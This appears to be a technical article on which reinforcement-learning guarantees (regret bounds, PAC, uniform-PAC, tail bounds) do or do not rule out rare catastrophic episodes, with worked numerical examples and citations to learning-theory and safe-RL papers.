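# Which learning objectives rule out rare catastrophic episodes

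## What a learning guarantee promises and how a disaster can still happen

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives rewards, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more. Researchers have applied it to video games, robot helicopters and language models. The main product of reinforcement learning theory is the performance guarantee, a theorem stating how well an algorithm will do in any environment of a given type.

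A learning guarantee can be true, and about as strong as mathematics allows, even if the algorithm occasionally has a disastrous run. Most guarantees limit an average, or the number of times the learner uses a poor policy, and a rare disaster hardly changes either figure.

### Episodes, returns and regret

In the standard set-up, an agent (the learner) interacts with an environment (everything else). At each step the agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Many tasks are divided into episodes, each a complete run, such as one game or one delivery, after which the agent starts afresh. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, contrasts these with continual tasks, where the interaction may go on forever.

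The return is the total reward collected in one episode. It varies from run to run even when the policy stays the same, because most environments contain some chance. Averaging over that chance gives the expected return of the policy, V(π). In the usual formulation the agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which *Reinforcement Learning* describes as an instance of the principle of maximum expected utility. (Later rewards often count for less, through a discount factor. When the length of an episode is known in advance, a designer can leave the discount out.)

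A learner does not know the best policy at the start, so it will spend some episodes on worse ones. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, keep score of this with two quantities. The gap in episode k is the expected return that the learner gives up by not using the best policy:

Δ(k) = V(best policy) − V(policy used in episode k)

Regret is the running total of the gaps after K episodes:

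R(K) = Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(K)

Both formulas contain only expected returns, not what actually happened in episode k. If the learner uses the best policy and the episode ends in a crash through bad luck, the gap for that episode is still zero.

### What kind of statement a guarantee is

Some guarantees bound the expected regret, E[R(K)] ≤ F(K), where the expectation averages over all randomness, including chance in the learner's early experience. Others guarantee that the regret R(K) stays below F(K, δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. The user chooses the failure probability δ beforehand, typically around 0.05 or 0.01.

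In either case theorists want F to grow more slowly than K ("sublinear" regret), so that the regret per episode shrinks towards zero. For episodic problems, the slowest growth that an algorithm can guarantee in the worst case is roughly the square root of K.

Both kinds of statement leave much unspecified. Regret is a sum, so, as Dann and colleagues point out, a few severe mistakes can produce the same regret as many small ones. In their example of drug treatment, a doctor would very much like to distinguish infrequent severe complications from frequent minor side effects.

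The high-probability version also describes the distribution of regret at only one point, set by the choice of δ, as Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025) observe in *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*. It doesn't show how large regret can get beyond that point, and it can get very large. They cite work by Fan and Glynn on bandits, simple problems in which each episode is a single choice. Fan and Glynn found that when algorithms are tuned for the best possible expected regret, the distribution of their regret has an extremely heavy tail. It is close to a truncated Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values unusually often.

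### A careful policy and a fast one

Suppose a learner can choose between two policies, Careful and Fast. Careful returns 0.99 in every episode. Fast usually returns 1, but with probability p = 0.001 the episode ends in disaster and it returns 0. The learner faces 100,000 episodes.

| Over 100,000 episodes | Careful | Fast |
|--|--|--|
| Expected return per episode | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Expected total return | 99,000 | 99,900 |
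| Expected number of disasters | 0 | 100 |
| Gap per episode | 0.009 | 0 |
| Regret | 900 | 0 |

Fast is the best policy by the usual standard, so its gap is zero and it accumulates no regret, however many of its episodes end badly. Careful has no disasters, but its gap is 0.009 per episode, which gives it a regret of 900 over 100,000 episodes. Adding up the outcomes gives the same figure, because fast gains 0.01 over careful in each of about 99,900 good episodes (999 in total) and loses 0.99 in each of about 100 disasters (99 in total).

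Whether fast is better than careful depends on what the 0 stands for. If a disaster is a lost game of chess, fast is better, and careful gives up points for no benefit. If a disaster is a patient's death, either 0 is too high a score for it or the average is the wrong objective.

Heger published a similar example in 1994, which García and Fernández (2015) reproduce in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It has two policies whose expected returns are 311 and 310, leaving aside a small term common to both. Their worst-case returns are 44 and 310. Anyone who maximises the average return chooses the first policy, which is better on average by only one point.

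### When there is no next episode

All the sums above assume that the learner begins the next episode after a disaster. This is true of a chess program, but Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, give the counterexample of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a deadly crash by driving more safely later.

Suppose the first disaster in the example makes every later episode return 0. Fast now gets through 999 good episodes on average before it crashes, so its expected total return over the whole run drops from 99,900 to about 999. Careful still collects 99,000. The odds and rewards in each episode up to the first disaster are unchanged, but careful now returns nearly a hundred times as much as fast.

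Expected return can therefore reflect an irreversible catastrophe if the model of the task includes the irreversibility. Standard theory mostly leaves it out. According to Liaw and Plaut, theorists assume that rewards are bounded, and in tasks with many steps they also assume either that the environment resets after each episode or that the agent can reach any state from any other. Under such assumptions a learner can try everything, because it can always make up the loss.

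*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) argues that aiming for sublinear regret implicitly assumes catastrophe is impossible, because the learner may make any number of serious mistakes as long as its average regret per step goes to zero. A learner that caused √K disasters in K episodes would have caused about 316 after 100,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million, even though its rate of disaster kept falling. The paper sets a much stronger objective, that the total chance of catastrophe should go to zero as the run gets longer.

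Sometimes engineers can carry out the reset in practice. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that an AI company could use to show that an automated research agent is safe. The argument relies on a bound on the agent's error rate, so it needs a setting where a small rate of errors is tolerable. In the sketch, the agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours. The company then takes out the agent's report and resets the datacentre.

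They call this a low-stakes setting, a term they take from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. *Low Stakes Alignment* (Christiano, 2021) defines a situation as low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. More exactly, the damage a system could do before its developers retrain it has to be small compared with the total value at stake. Where that holds, average behaviour is what matters, and a regret-type bound is the right tool.

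Little theory covers environments where some mistakes are irreversible. The UK AI Security Institute's *Learning Theory* research agenda lists as a new question whether any algorithm can keep regret sublinear when the environment contains irreversible traps and may also lie outside the set of environments the learner considers. Engineers have begun to work on practical safeguards. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for learning without resets, comes with a safety layer that estimates the agent's chance of getting back to its starting conditions and lets the ordinary policy act only while that estimate stays above a threshold.

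### A risk budget for the whole run

If one catastrophe is one too many, the number to watch is the chance of at least one over the whole run. With a disaster probability of p in each episode, the chance of surviving K episodes is (1 − p)^K, so

lifetime risk = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Plaut and colleagues multiply survival chances step by step in the same way. Each chance is conditional on no catastrophe so far, so the steps need not be independent and p need not stay constant. If Kp is small, the lifetime risk is about Kp.

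This table again shows "fast" over 100,000 episodes, for decreasing values of p. The expected-disasters column assumes a reset after each disaster.

| Disaster probability p | Expected return of fast | Expected disasters | Chance of at least one |
|--|--|--|--|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.999 | 100 | practically certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9999 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.99999 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.999999 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
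| 1 in 10 million | 0.9999999 | 0.01 | 1% |

Keeping the lifetime risk to 1% over 100,000 episodes therefore requires a p of about 1 in 10 million. Fast's p of 1 in 1,000 is about ten thousand times too high, and its cumulative risk reaches about 1% after only ten episodes.

The expected return, in the second column, changes by less than 0.001 from the top row to the bottom, a difference that an experimenter comparing averages could easily miss. Over the same rows, the lifetime risk falls from near certainty to 1 in 100.

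### Four routes to a disaster

A criterion can close off one way for disasters to happen and leave another wide open. Four routes are worth keeping apart.

Disasters can happen while the learner is still learning, because it has to find out which policies are bad and often does so by using them. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, note that common exploration methods choose actions at random, or treat whatever is unexplored as promising, without trying to avoid danger. Exploring this way loses some points in a video game, but it may crash a robot helicopter.

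A learner can have fairly low regret and still cause many disasters. Suppose the example included a third policy, reckless, which ends in disaster every time. A learner that runs reckless for its first 300 episodes and then settles on fast has a regret of about 300, a third of careful's, and can expect about 400 disasters. Being clever doesn't always help the learner avoid disaster either. Liaw and Plaut describe a "Heaven or Hell" problem with two untried actions, one unboundedly good and the other unboundedly bad. If the agent can tell them apart only by trying them, it has to guess.

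A disaster can also come from bad luck under a policy that the criterion approves, even after learning has finished and gone well. The learner may know p to ten decimal places, and fast will still crash once in a thousand episodes. García and Fernández distinguish this inherent uncertainty, which belongs to the environment, from parameter uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the task exactly. More data reduces only parameter uncertainty.

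A regret bound that holds with probability 1 − δ places no limit on what happens in the delta event, when the bound fails. Dann and colleagues prove that an algorithm can satisfy such a bound and still have an expected regret that grows in proportion to the number of episodes. For example, suppose δ = 0.01 and one learner in a hundred, misled by unrepresentative early data, runs reckless forever. That alone adds 1,000 expected disasters over 100,000 episodes, ten times as many as fast has. Nobody would build such a learner on purpose, and real algorithms may fail much more mildly, but the bound does not rule this failure out.

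Khodadadian and Moharrami bound the whole tail of regret, meaning the probability of every large value at once, for standard algorithms with a modified exploration bonus. This bonus is the extra credit given to actions the algorithm has rarely tried. Theirs grows with a power of the number of episodes instead of its logarithm. A larger power makes the chance of misleading data fall faster, but it raises their bound on expected regret. It also keeps the learner exploring for longer, which is harmless in a world with resets but seems to do more harm than good in a world with traps.

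Finally, the model may be wrong. Every guarantee depends on assumptions about the world and about what the reward measures, and δ does not include the chance that those assumptions are false. Suppose p was 0.001 in testing but is 0.02 in use. Fast then has an expected return of 0.98, which is lower than careful's, and 2,000 expected disasters. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that learned to clean on factory floors and uses the same harsh materials in an office.

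The designer can also define catastrophe wrongly. If a designer rewards a robot for moving a box and forgets about the vase in its path, the robot will probably break the vase. In the running example, the same mistake would make the reward function record a disaster as a 1. Fast would then have a perfect record, and any criterion based on recorded returns would rank it above careful, however much weight the criterion puts on the worst episodes.

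### Four views of what the objective should be

Researchers disagree about what a learner should aim at. Some would still maximize average return, but with a penalty for catastrophe large enough to reflect how bad it is. Others use a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, which limits, with high probability, the number of episodes in which the policy's expected return falls short of the optimal policy's by more than a chosen tolerance. A third group borrows tools from finance and judges a policy by its worst episodes, for instance by the average return over the worst 1%.

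The strictest approach is to forbid catastrophes outright and have the learner pursue reward only within that limit. *Learning with Catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defines a catastrophe as something we are unwilling to let happen even once.

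## Maximising average return with catastrophe priced in

A designer who worries about disasters can leave the learner's objective alone and correct the reward instead. In the running example a disaster returned 0, which is far too high a score for a death. Suppose the designer replaces it with −L, where L is a penalty as large as the harm deserves. Careful still returns 0.99, and the expected return of fast becomes

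(1 − p) − pL

Careful is now the better policy whenever L exceeds 0.01/p − 1. At p = 0.001 the threshold is 9, so a modest penalty reverses the ranking. At one disaster per million episodes, the threshold is 9,999.

### The expected-utility argument

The case for treating catastrophe as a penalty within the average return rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theorem assumes four things about a person choosing between gambles. They can compare any two gambles, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Mixing both gambles with the same chance of some third outcome doesn't reverse their preference (independence). And no outcome is so bad that they would refuse even the smallest chance of it, whatever they stood to gain (continuity). Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if maximising the average of some numerical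 score, called utility.

A utility function can weight bad outcomes as heavily as its designer likes. Someone who thinks a death is a million times worse than a late delivery can put that ratio into the rewards, and the average return will reflect it. On this view, the complaint that averages ignore disasters is really about badly written reward functions.

A defender can also argue that only a rule with a single penalty for disasters removes every opportunity to increase the return without increasing the expected number of disasters. Suppose a company has delivery robots in two cities. Its safety rule lets the robots in one city accept a one-in-a-million chance of disaster to gain 0.01, but makes the robots in the other refuse a one-in-ten-million chance for the same gain. The rule therefore treats a disaster as a loss of at most 10,000 in the first city and at least 100,000 in the second.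 If the company refused one of the larger risks and accepted ten of the smaller ones, the expected number of disasters would stay the same, but the gain would be 0.1 instead of 0.01.

The theorem, however, applies to the utility of the whole run. Adding up returns across episodes also assumes that ten disasters are ten times as bad as one. That assumption fails if the first disaster would close the company, and the designer then has to assign a utility to the run as a whole.

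The same arithmetic can include the risks of learning. Suppose L = 9,999, the run lasts 100,000 episodes, and the designer doesn't know whether fast is harmless (p = 0) or crashes once in a thousand episodes. The learner could use fast until the first disaster and then switch to careful for good. If fast is harmless, this gains 0.01 per episode, or 1,000 in all. If fast is dangerous, the learner gains about 10 and then almost certainly loses about 10,000. Trying fast therefore raises expected total return only if the chance that it is dangerous is below about 9%. Above that, a learner that maximises expected total return never tries fast, even without a separate safety rule.

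That is a strong result for the pricing view. Most of the trouble comes from the algorithms that are supposed to carry it out.

### Regret bounds and the size of the penalty

Few learning algorithms do the calculation above, because it requires a probability for every way the world might be, and nobody can compute the best plan exactly in large tasks. Most theoretical work proves regret bounds instead.

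Those theorems assume that returns lie in a fixed range, usually 0 to 1. If a disaster returns −L, the range is L + 1 wide, and the designer has to divide every return by L + 1 before the theorems apply. A wholly disastrous episode then adds at most 1 to the regret, whatever L is. A regret bound of order √K therefore still allows about 316 such episodes in 100,000, the same as with no penalty. Raising L from 9 to 9,999 multiplies both the regret from each disaster and the total regret the bound allows by a thousand in the original units, the latter from about 3,200 to 3.2 million.

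This is a limit rather than a forecast, since a competent algorithm would need only a handful of trials to drop a policy that crashed every time. Policies that crash very rarely, like fast, are harder to judge, and for these the penalty creates another problem.

### What a large penalty costs in data

At L = 9,999, returns span a range of 10,000, and a good fast episode beats a careful one by only 0.01, a millionth of that range. To learn whether fast is worth using, the learner has to estimate average returns to about that precision. The error of an average over n episodes shrinks like 1/√n, so a precision of ε requires on the order of 1/ε² episodes, which is a trillion when ε is a millionth. A regret bound of order √K gives the same figure, because the regret per episode, 1/√K, falls below ε only when K passes 1/ε².

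The figure of a trillion is based on returns varying as much as the range allows, as they would if half of all episodes ended in disaster. Rare disasters produce far less variance. The variance of fast on the rescaled returns is p(1 − p), or about a millionth if p is a millionth.

Zhou, Zhang and Du (2023), in *Sharp Variance-Dependent Bounds in Reinforcement Learning*, designed an algorithm that exploits low variance automatically, without knowing it in advance. Leaving out logarithms, its regret is at most of order

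√(V × S × A) + Γ × S × A

where S is the number of states (distinct situations), A the number of actions and Γ the largest number of states that a single action can lead to. V is the smaller of two quantities: the total variance along the paths that the learner actually took, and K times the variance of the most variable policy.

How a bound adds up variance matters a great deal for catastrophes. An earlier bound by Zanette and Brunskill multiplied the variance of the noisiest step by the number of steps in an episode, so one dangerous step among a thousand counted as if all thousand were equally dangerous. Zhou and colleagues instead add the variances along the path. They also limit only the total reward in an episode, so all of it may arrive in one step, as a penalty for a crash would.

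With this kind of bound, the learner needs about p/ε² episodes instead of 1/ε². The table applies both formulas at the penalty where careful and fast have the same average return. It omits constants, logarithms and the numbers of states and actions.

| Disaster probability p | Penalty L at the tie | 0.01 as a share of the range | Episodes, worst-case bound | Episodes, variance-aware bound |
|--|--|--|--|--|
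| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 million | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 9,999 | 1 in 1 million | 1 trillion | 1 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 99,999 | 1 in 10 million | 100 trillion | 10 million |

The saving in the third row is a factor of a million. But the last column is still 1/p, the number of fast episodes in which one should expect a single disaster, because until a disaster happens, a policy that crashes once in a million episodes produces the same data as a policy that never crashes. Better statistics can avoid the other 999,999 or so disasters that the worst-case figure would involve, but the learner still needs one disaster to tell the two policies apart.

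Removing chance altogether doesn't prevent catastrophe either. Zhou and colleagues note that in a fully deterministic environment, the best achievable regret is of order S × A and doesn't grow with the number of episodes. The learner tries roughly every action in every state once, including any catastrophic ones, unless somebody tells it beforehand which to avoid.

Telling the learner how bad a disaster would be is useful even if nobody knows how likely it is. *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood* (Gupta, Sethi and Agrawal, 2026) studies learners that aren't given the scale of their rewards in advance. A learner that is told only that rewards are bounded, and not what the bounds are, cannot keep its expected regret to logarithmic growth on every problem. A designer can remove that obstacle by stating L.

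They also give an example of how an unseen outcome misleads a learner. One option always gives a reward of 1. The other averages 2, but it gives 0 except on rare occasions, when it gives a large reward, such as 2,000 once in a thousand tries. A learner that builds its confidence limits only from rewards it has already seen will try the second option once, almost certainly get 0, and never try it again. A larger bonus for exploring doesn't help, because the learner doesn't consider rewards higher than those it has seen.

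The opposite problem arises when such a learner has never seen a disaster. After a thousand fast episodes that all return 1, it has no evidence that a return of −9,999 is possible.

Gupta and colleagues adopt forced exploration as the remedy. By round t their algorithm has tried every option at least g(t) times, where g grows slightly faster than the logarithm. This can find a hidden large reward with few trials, but it is a bad way to find a hidden disaster. If g(t) is the square of the natural logarithm of t, the schedule forces about 133 trials of each option in 100,000 rounds, so a reckless option that crashes every time would cause about 133 disasters.

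### Good algorithms with very bad runs

Most research on how regret varies around its average is about bandits, single-choice problems in which the learner sees only the reward of the option it picked.

For these problems, the lowest expected regret that any sensible algorithm can reach grows like the logarithm of the number of rounds T, multiplied by a constant that depends on how hard the options are to tell apart. Several standard algorithms reach this bound exactly, including KL-UCB, which picks the option with the highest plausible average, and Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best.

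Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, worked out how heavy the regret tail of these algorithms is. For a wide class of reward distributions,

P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x

for all x from a small power of T up to a fixed fraction of T. The sign ≈ here means that the logarithms of the two sides have a ratio that tends to 1, so the formula gives the rate of decline and not exact probabilities. Taken at face value for 100,000 rounds, it puts the chance of a regret above 1,000 at about 1 in 1,000, and above 10,000 at about 1 in 10,000.

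If average regret is of order log T, Markov's inequality limits the chance of regret proportional to T to about log(T)/T. The algorithms optimised for average regret come close to that limit, so they have roughly as many terrible runs as their averages allow.

The cause is bad luck in the first few trials of the best option. The algorithm then rates that option as inferior and tries it only about log T times in the whole run, so it gathers very little evidence that could correct the mistake. About log T unlucky rewards are enough to make the mistake last to the end. The chance of an unlucky streak falls exponentially with its length, so the chance of a streak of about log T falls only as a power of T. For instance, the probability of seventeen tails in a row is about 1 in 131,000, which is not far from 1/T when T is 100,000.

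The opposite mistake, overrating a poor option, is normally much rarer. The algorithm keeps using the option it overrates, so the mistake would last only with roughly T lucky rewards. Fan and Glynn show that in runs with large regret, the observed averages of the inferior options are close to their true values.

That reassurance is weaker when disasters are rare. If fast is the inferior policy, every episode without a disaster counts as a lucky reward, and at p = 1 in a million, the first disaster takes a million episodes to occur on average.

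### Regret in the running example

The 1/x tail holds for most continuous reward distributions. The tail is lighter, but still follows a power law, if the worst possible reward has positive probability, as it does when options either succeed or fail. With two options that succeed with probabilities a and b, where a > b, the tail of KL-UCB is about x to the power −log(1 − a)/log(1 − b). This approaches 1/x as a and b get closer.

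In *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, Panda and Agrawal (2026) extended this analysis from textbook distributions to rewards assumed only to be bounded, and to heavy-tailed rewards with a known limit on one of their moments. They prove that an optimal algorithm's regret tail falls at least about as fast as 1/x in these settings. They find the exact rate when rewards come from a known, finite list of values, but for bounded rewards in general, a gap remains between their upper and lower bounds on the tail.

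The running example has such a finite list: 0, 0.99 and 1. With a disaster worth 0 and p = 0.001, fast is the better policy, and their formula gives a tail of about x^(−1.5). In the runs with large regret, fast crashed early, and the learner switched to careful and stayed with it. These runs are the safest of all, so the heavy tail of regret here comes from learners that were too cautious.

The example becomes dangerous if the returns of careful vary a little around 0.99 and L is 19. The expected return of fast is then 0.98, so careful is better by 0.01. But if the early returns of careful average only 0.95, the learner will settle on fast, with about 100 disasters expected in 100,000 episodes. It will keep choosing fast even after it has learned the value of fast correctly, because 0.98 is still higher than 0.95. Only more trials of careful would correct the low estimate.

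A user who dislikes large regret might choose to minimise the expected value of its square, or of some other power above 1. Algorithms tuned to minimise expected regret do very badly on such measures. Where the 1/x tail holds, the expected square of the regret grows almost in proportion to the number of rounds, T, while the square of the expected regret grows only like (log T)². For 100,000 rounds, the first is on the scale of 100,000 and the second on the scale of 133.

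Small errors in the assumptions make the tail even heavier. Fan and Glynn consider KL-UCB tuned for rewards with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution of a given variance. If the true variance is twice as large, the tail falls only like 1/√x, and the expected regret grows at least about as fast as √T instead of log T. Dependence between successive rewards has a similar effect. In one of their examples, the better option succeeds 80% of the time, 12 percentage points more than the other. The tail exponent is −1.41 if the better option's successes are independent, but −0.61 if they come in streaks, so that a failure is followed by a success only half the time.

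With a penalty for disaster, the first of these errors is easy to make. Fast shows no variation until it crashes. But with p = 1 in a million and L = 9,999, its true standard deviation is 10, a thousand times the difference of 0.01 the learner is trying to detect. A designer who set the variance from ordinary operation would be wrong by far more than a factor of two.

### Paying for a lighter tail

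The obvious fix is to keep trying options that look inferior. Fan and Glynn show that if KL-UCB explores 1 + b times as much, the probability of a regret above x falls at least as fast as x^(−(1+b)). If we treat that expression as the exact probability, raising b from 0 to 1 reduces the chance of a regret above 1,000 from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. Expected regret is also multiplied by 1 + b, and they prove that no algorithm can achieve such a tail on every problem with less expected regret. For Gaussian rewards, the extra exploration also keeps expected regret logarithmic when the variance is underestimated, as long as the true variance is no more than 1 + b times the assumed one.

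A power-law tail is still heavy. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, asked whether an algorithm could make the probability of large regret fall exponentially in some power of T. They found that this is impossible if expected regret must grow more slowly than any positive power of T on each fixed problem, but possible if expected regret only has to be of order √T in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors.

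Their design changes only the exploration bonus. For an option tried n times, the usual bonus is proportional to √(log T / n). Theirs is proportional to √(T log T)/n, which is larger by a factor of √(T/n). The larger initial bonus prevents a few bad results from making the algorithm abandon the best option. The bonus also shrinks faster as trials accumulate, so the algorithm doesn't explore forever. For two options, the chance of a regret proportional to T then falls like exp(−c√T) for some constant c. They prove that no algorithm with worst-case expected regret of order √T can make it fall faster.

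In a 500-round simulation with two options whose rewards averaged 0.2 and 0.8, always choosing the better one would collect about 400. The standard algorithms had a cluster of runs near 100, in which they chose the worse option almost every round. The new versions had almost no such runs, and with good tuning their average was just as high. At their best settings, the modified UCB averaged 393 and the ordinary one 390. Poor tuning can lower the average, however. With four options and a large exploration setting, the new version averaged only 310, against 369 for the standard algorithm at the same setting.

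Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, then worked out the full trade-off between expected regret and the chance of a large regret. If expected regret on each fixed problem may grow like T^β, where T is the length of the run, the chance of a regret above x can fall like exp(−T^β) when the algorithm knows T in advance, but only like exp(−x^β) when it doesn't. (Both expressions omit constants and logarithms.) With β = 1/4, T = 100,000 and x = 1,000, the exponents are about −18 and −6, so knowing T in advance can make such a regret much less likely.

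The tail for the forced-exploration algorithm of Gupta and colleagues lies between the power laws and these exponential tails. Here is how the main options compare, again without constants.

| Algorithm | Expected regret | Chance of regret above x |
|--|--|--|
| Optimised for the average (Fan and Glynn) | log T | 1/x |
| The same with 1 + b times the exploration | (1 + b) log T | x^(−(1+b)) |
| Forced exploration g (Gupta and colleagues) | g(T), slightly above log T | exp(−c × g(x)) |
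| Enlarged early bonus (Simchi-Levi and colleagues) | √T, up to logarithms | exp(−c × x/√T), for x well above √T |

Every design below the top row lightens the tail by trying apparently inferior options more often. This trade-off is good in a clinical trial with two acceptable drugs, but bad if an option looks inferior because it kills people. The design with the enlarged bonus alternates between the options for roughly the first √T rounds, regardless of the results. Over 100,000 rounds, that is on the order of 316 rounds, about half of them spent on the worse option.

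The constants that the table leaves out also depend on the penalty. For two options with Gaussian rewards of equal variance, Gupta and colleagues calculate that the chance of a regret proportional to T is about

exp(−g(T) × Δ²/(2σ²))

where Δ is the difference between the averages and σ the standard deviation. No algorithm with the same expected regret can make such runs rarer. Now take p = 2 in a million and L = 9,999. Careful is better than fast by 0.01, and the standard deviation of fast is about 14. With g(T) = 133, the exponent comes to roughly 0.00003, so the formula offers no protection at all. A Gaussian is a poor model of a rare disaster, and the figure shows only the scale of the problem. But the reason is general: a large penalty increases the noise far more than it increases the difference between the policies.

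Bounds for longer tasks have the same weakness. Khodadadian and Moharrami's tail bound for reinforcement learning starts from a baseline regret that is inversely proportional to the smallest gap between the best action and the next best anywhere in the task. If the penalty shrinks that gap to a millionth of the range, the baseline is far above 100,000, which is the most regret that 100,000 rescaled episodes could produce.

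### Disasters that cause no regret

Even the best possible bound on the chance of large regret covers only the learner's choices, not bad luck under the policy with the highest average return. Simchi-Levi and colleagues split the learner's shortfall into regret from choosing worse options and noise in the rewards of the options it chose. They bound the noise separately, showing that the chance it lowers the total reward by more than x over T rounds is at most exp(−x²/(2σ²T)), where σ measures the spread of a single reward.

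This limit is tight for ordinary rewards, but it can be almost uninformative when the return includes a penalty for catastrophe. If L = 9,999 and the designer knows only the range of returns, the standard choice for σ is half the range, or 5,000. Over 100,000 episodes, the bound falls to 37% only at a loss of about 2.2 million, equivalent to some 220 disasters. Knowing p would allow a much tighter bound.

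Suppose the designer knows that p is 1 in a million and sets L at 5,000. Fast is then the better policy. A learner that uses it from the start has zero regret in every possible run, so its regret has the lightest possible tail, but its lifetime risk of catastrophe is still 9.5%. A defender of pricing will accept that risk because Fast adds about 1,000 to the run's return, while the expected loss from catastrophe is about 500.

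The defence is sound if 5,000 accurately measures the harm. If the true harm is 20,000, the careful policy was better. The mistake will never show up in the measured regret, because regret is calculated with the same L.

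## Counting bad policies: PAC, uniform-PAC and last-iterate guarantees

Regret does not distinguish a few severe errors from many mild ones, no matter how large a penalty the designer puts on disaster. Dann and colleagues argue that this is a serious fault in medicine, because even an algorithm with the best possible regret bound could give the worst treatment to infinitely many patients.

Their alternative is a guarantee that limits how many episodes the learner can spend on policies that fall short of the best by more than 0.5, by more than 0.1, and so on.

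### Four definitions

In an endless run, let N(ε) be the number of episodes whose gap exceeds ε. Each criterion below sets a limit F in advance and allows a failure probability δ.

| Criterion | Formal statement | In plain words |
|--|--|--|
| High-probability regret | For each K, P(R(K) > F(K, δ)) ≤ δ | The total shortfall after K episodes probably stays below a limit that grows with K |
| PAC | For one chosen ε, P(N(ε) > F(ε, δ)) ≤ δ | The number of errors above one chosen size probably stays below a limit |
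| Uniform-PAC | P(N(ε) > F(ε, δ) for some ε > 0) ≤ δ | The same, for errors of every size at once |
| Uniform last-iterate (ULI) | P(Δ(k) > F(k, δ) for some k) ≤ δ | Probably no episode at all has a gap above a limit that shrinks over time |

In the two PAC criteria, F may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, log(1/δ) and the size of the task. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ULI, the newest of the four criteria, with an F that is a power of 1/k multiplied by logarithms.

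Researchers also use "PAC" for a weaker guarantee. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the term to a learner that interacts with its environment and then, with probability at least 1 − δ, outputs one policy within ε of the best. *EUBRL* (2025) follows the older practice of counting bad episodes throughout learning. The difference matters for safety because the weaker guarantee doesn't limit what the learner does before it outputs the policy, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a hospital.

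### Errors that never stop

A PAC guarantee covers only errors larger than the chosen ε. With ε = 0.01, a learner could use careful forever, because its gap of 0.009 is below ε. Dann and colleagues treat this as a defect, and many PAC algorithms have it by design, because they stop learning once they have found a policy within ε of the best. A designer who wants no deaths would welcome a learner that settled on careful, but a learner that settled on fast would satisfy the guarantee just as well.

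Regret bounds have a different weakness, because a learner can satisfy one and still make the worst possible mistake infinitely often. He, Zhou and Gu (2021), in *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, describe a learner whose gap is 1 in every episode with a square number (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and 0 in all the others. Its regret after K episodes is at most √K, about as low as any algorithm can guarantee. In a run of 100,000 episodes, it makes the last of these mistakes in episode 99,856.

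Uniform-PAC rules out both patterns. With probability at least 1 − δ, N(ε) is finite for every ε > 0, so the gap exceeds each ε only finitely often and must shrink to zero.

A good uniform-PAC bound also limits regret. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and N(ε) ≤ C/ε² for every ε. The learner does worst if it makes the largest errors it can first and then works its way down. After K episodes it has reached errors of size e = √(C/K), and its regret is at most

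K × e + ∫ (C/ε²) dε, from ε = e to 1

Both terms are at most √(CK), so the regret is at most 2√(CK), which is the right order of growth.

An ordinary PAC bound gives a weaker regret guarantee. If the bound allows errors larger than a single fixed ε in at most 1/ε² episodes, the learner may make errors of size 1 in that many episodes and then errors of size ε forever, for a regret of about 1/ε² + εK over K episodes. Even with the best choice of ε, this is of order K^(2/3). For 100,000 episodes, ignoring constants, that is about 2,150, compared with 316 for regret of order √K.

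### A finite count or a low average

However, a uniform-PAC algorithm cannot also guarantee sublinear expected regret over an endless run. Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can combine such regret with a finite PAC bound for small ε on every problem with two options that either succeed or fail.

The proof compares two worlds. In the first, option A succeeds 55% of the time and option B 50%. A learner with a finite PAC bound must, with high probability, stop choosing B after some number of tries, N. In the second, A still succeeds 55% of the time, but B succeeds 60% of the time. An unlucky series of tries could still make B look as if it succeeds only 50% of the time. Each try of B makes a given history at most 20% less likely in the second world than in the first, so the chance that the learner abandons B by mistake is at least roughly 0.8^N, or about 1% if N is 20. In those runs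 it loses 0.05 per episode forever, so expected regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

The learner can avoid this only by going back to B infinitely often, even in the world where B is worse. In that world N(ε) is then infinite, so the PAC bound fails.

The conflict is less severe in practice than the theorem suggests. With N = 100, the guaranteed chance of a lasting mistake is only about 2 in 10 billion. A designer who knows the length of the run, K, can also set δ = 1/K. A failure of the guarantee then adds at most 1 to the expected regret, even if every episode has a gap of 1 when it fails. Designers can also convert any algorithm with sublinear regret into one with a PAC guarantee, as He and colleagues point out.

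For dangerous options, though, the theorem describes a real choice. A learner with sublinear expected regret in an endless run has to keep trying the reckless policy, since a good policy could in principle have started with a long series of failures. A PAC learner can drop the reckless policy for good, but it accepts a small chance of dropping the best policy by mistake. That tradeoff is much better when mistakes kill people.

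### How UBEV keeps the count finite

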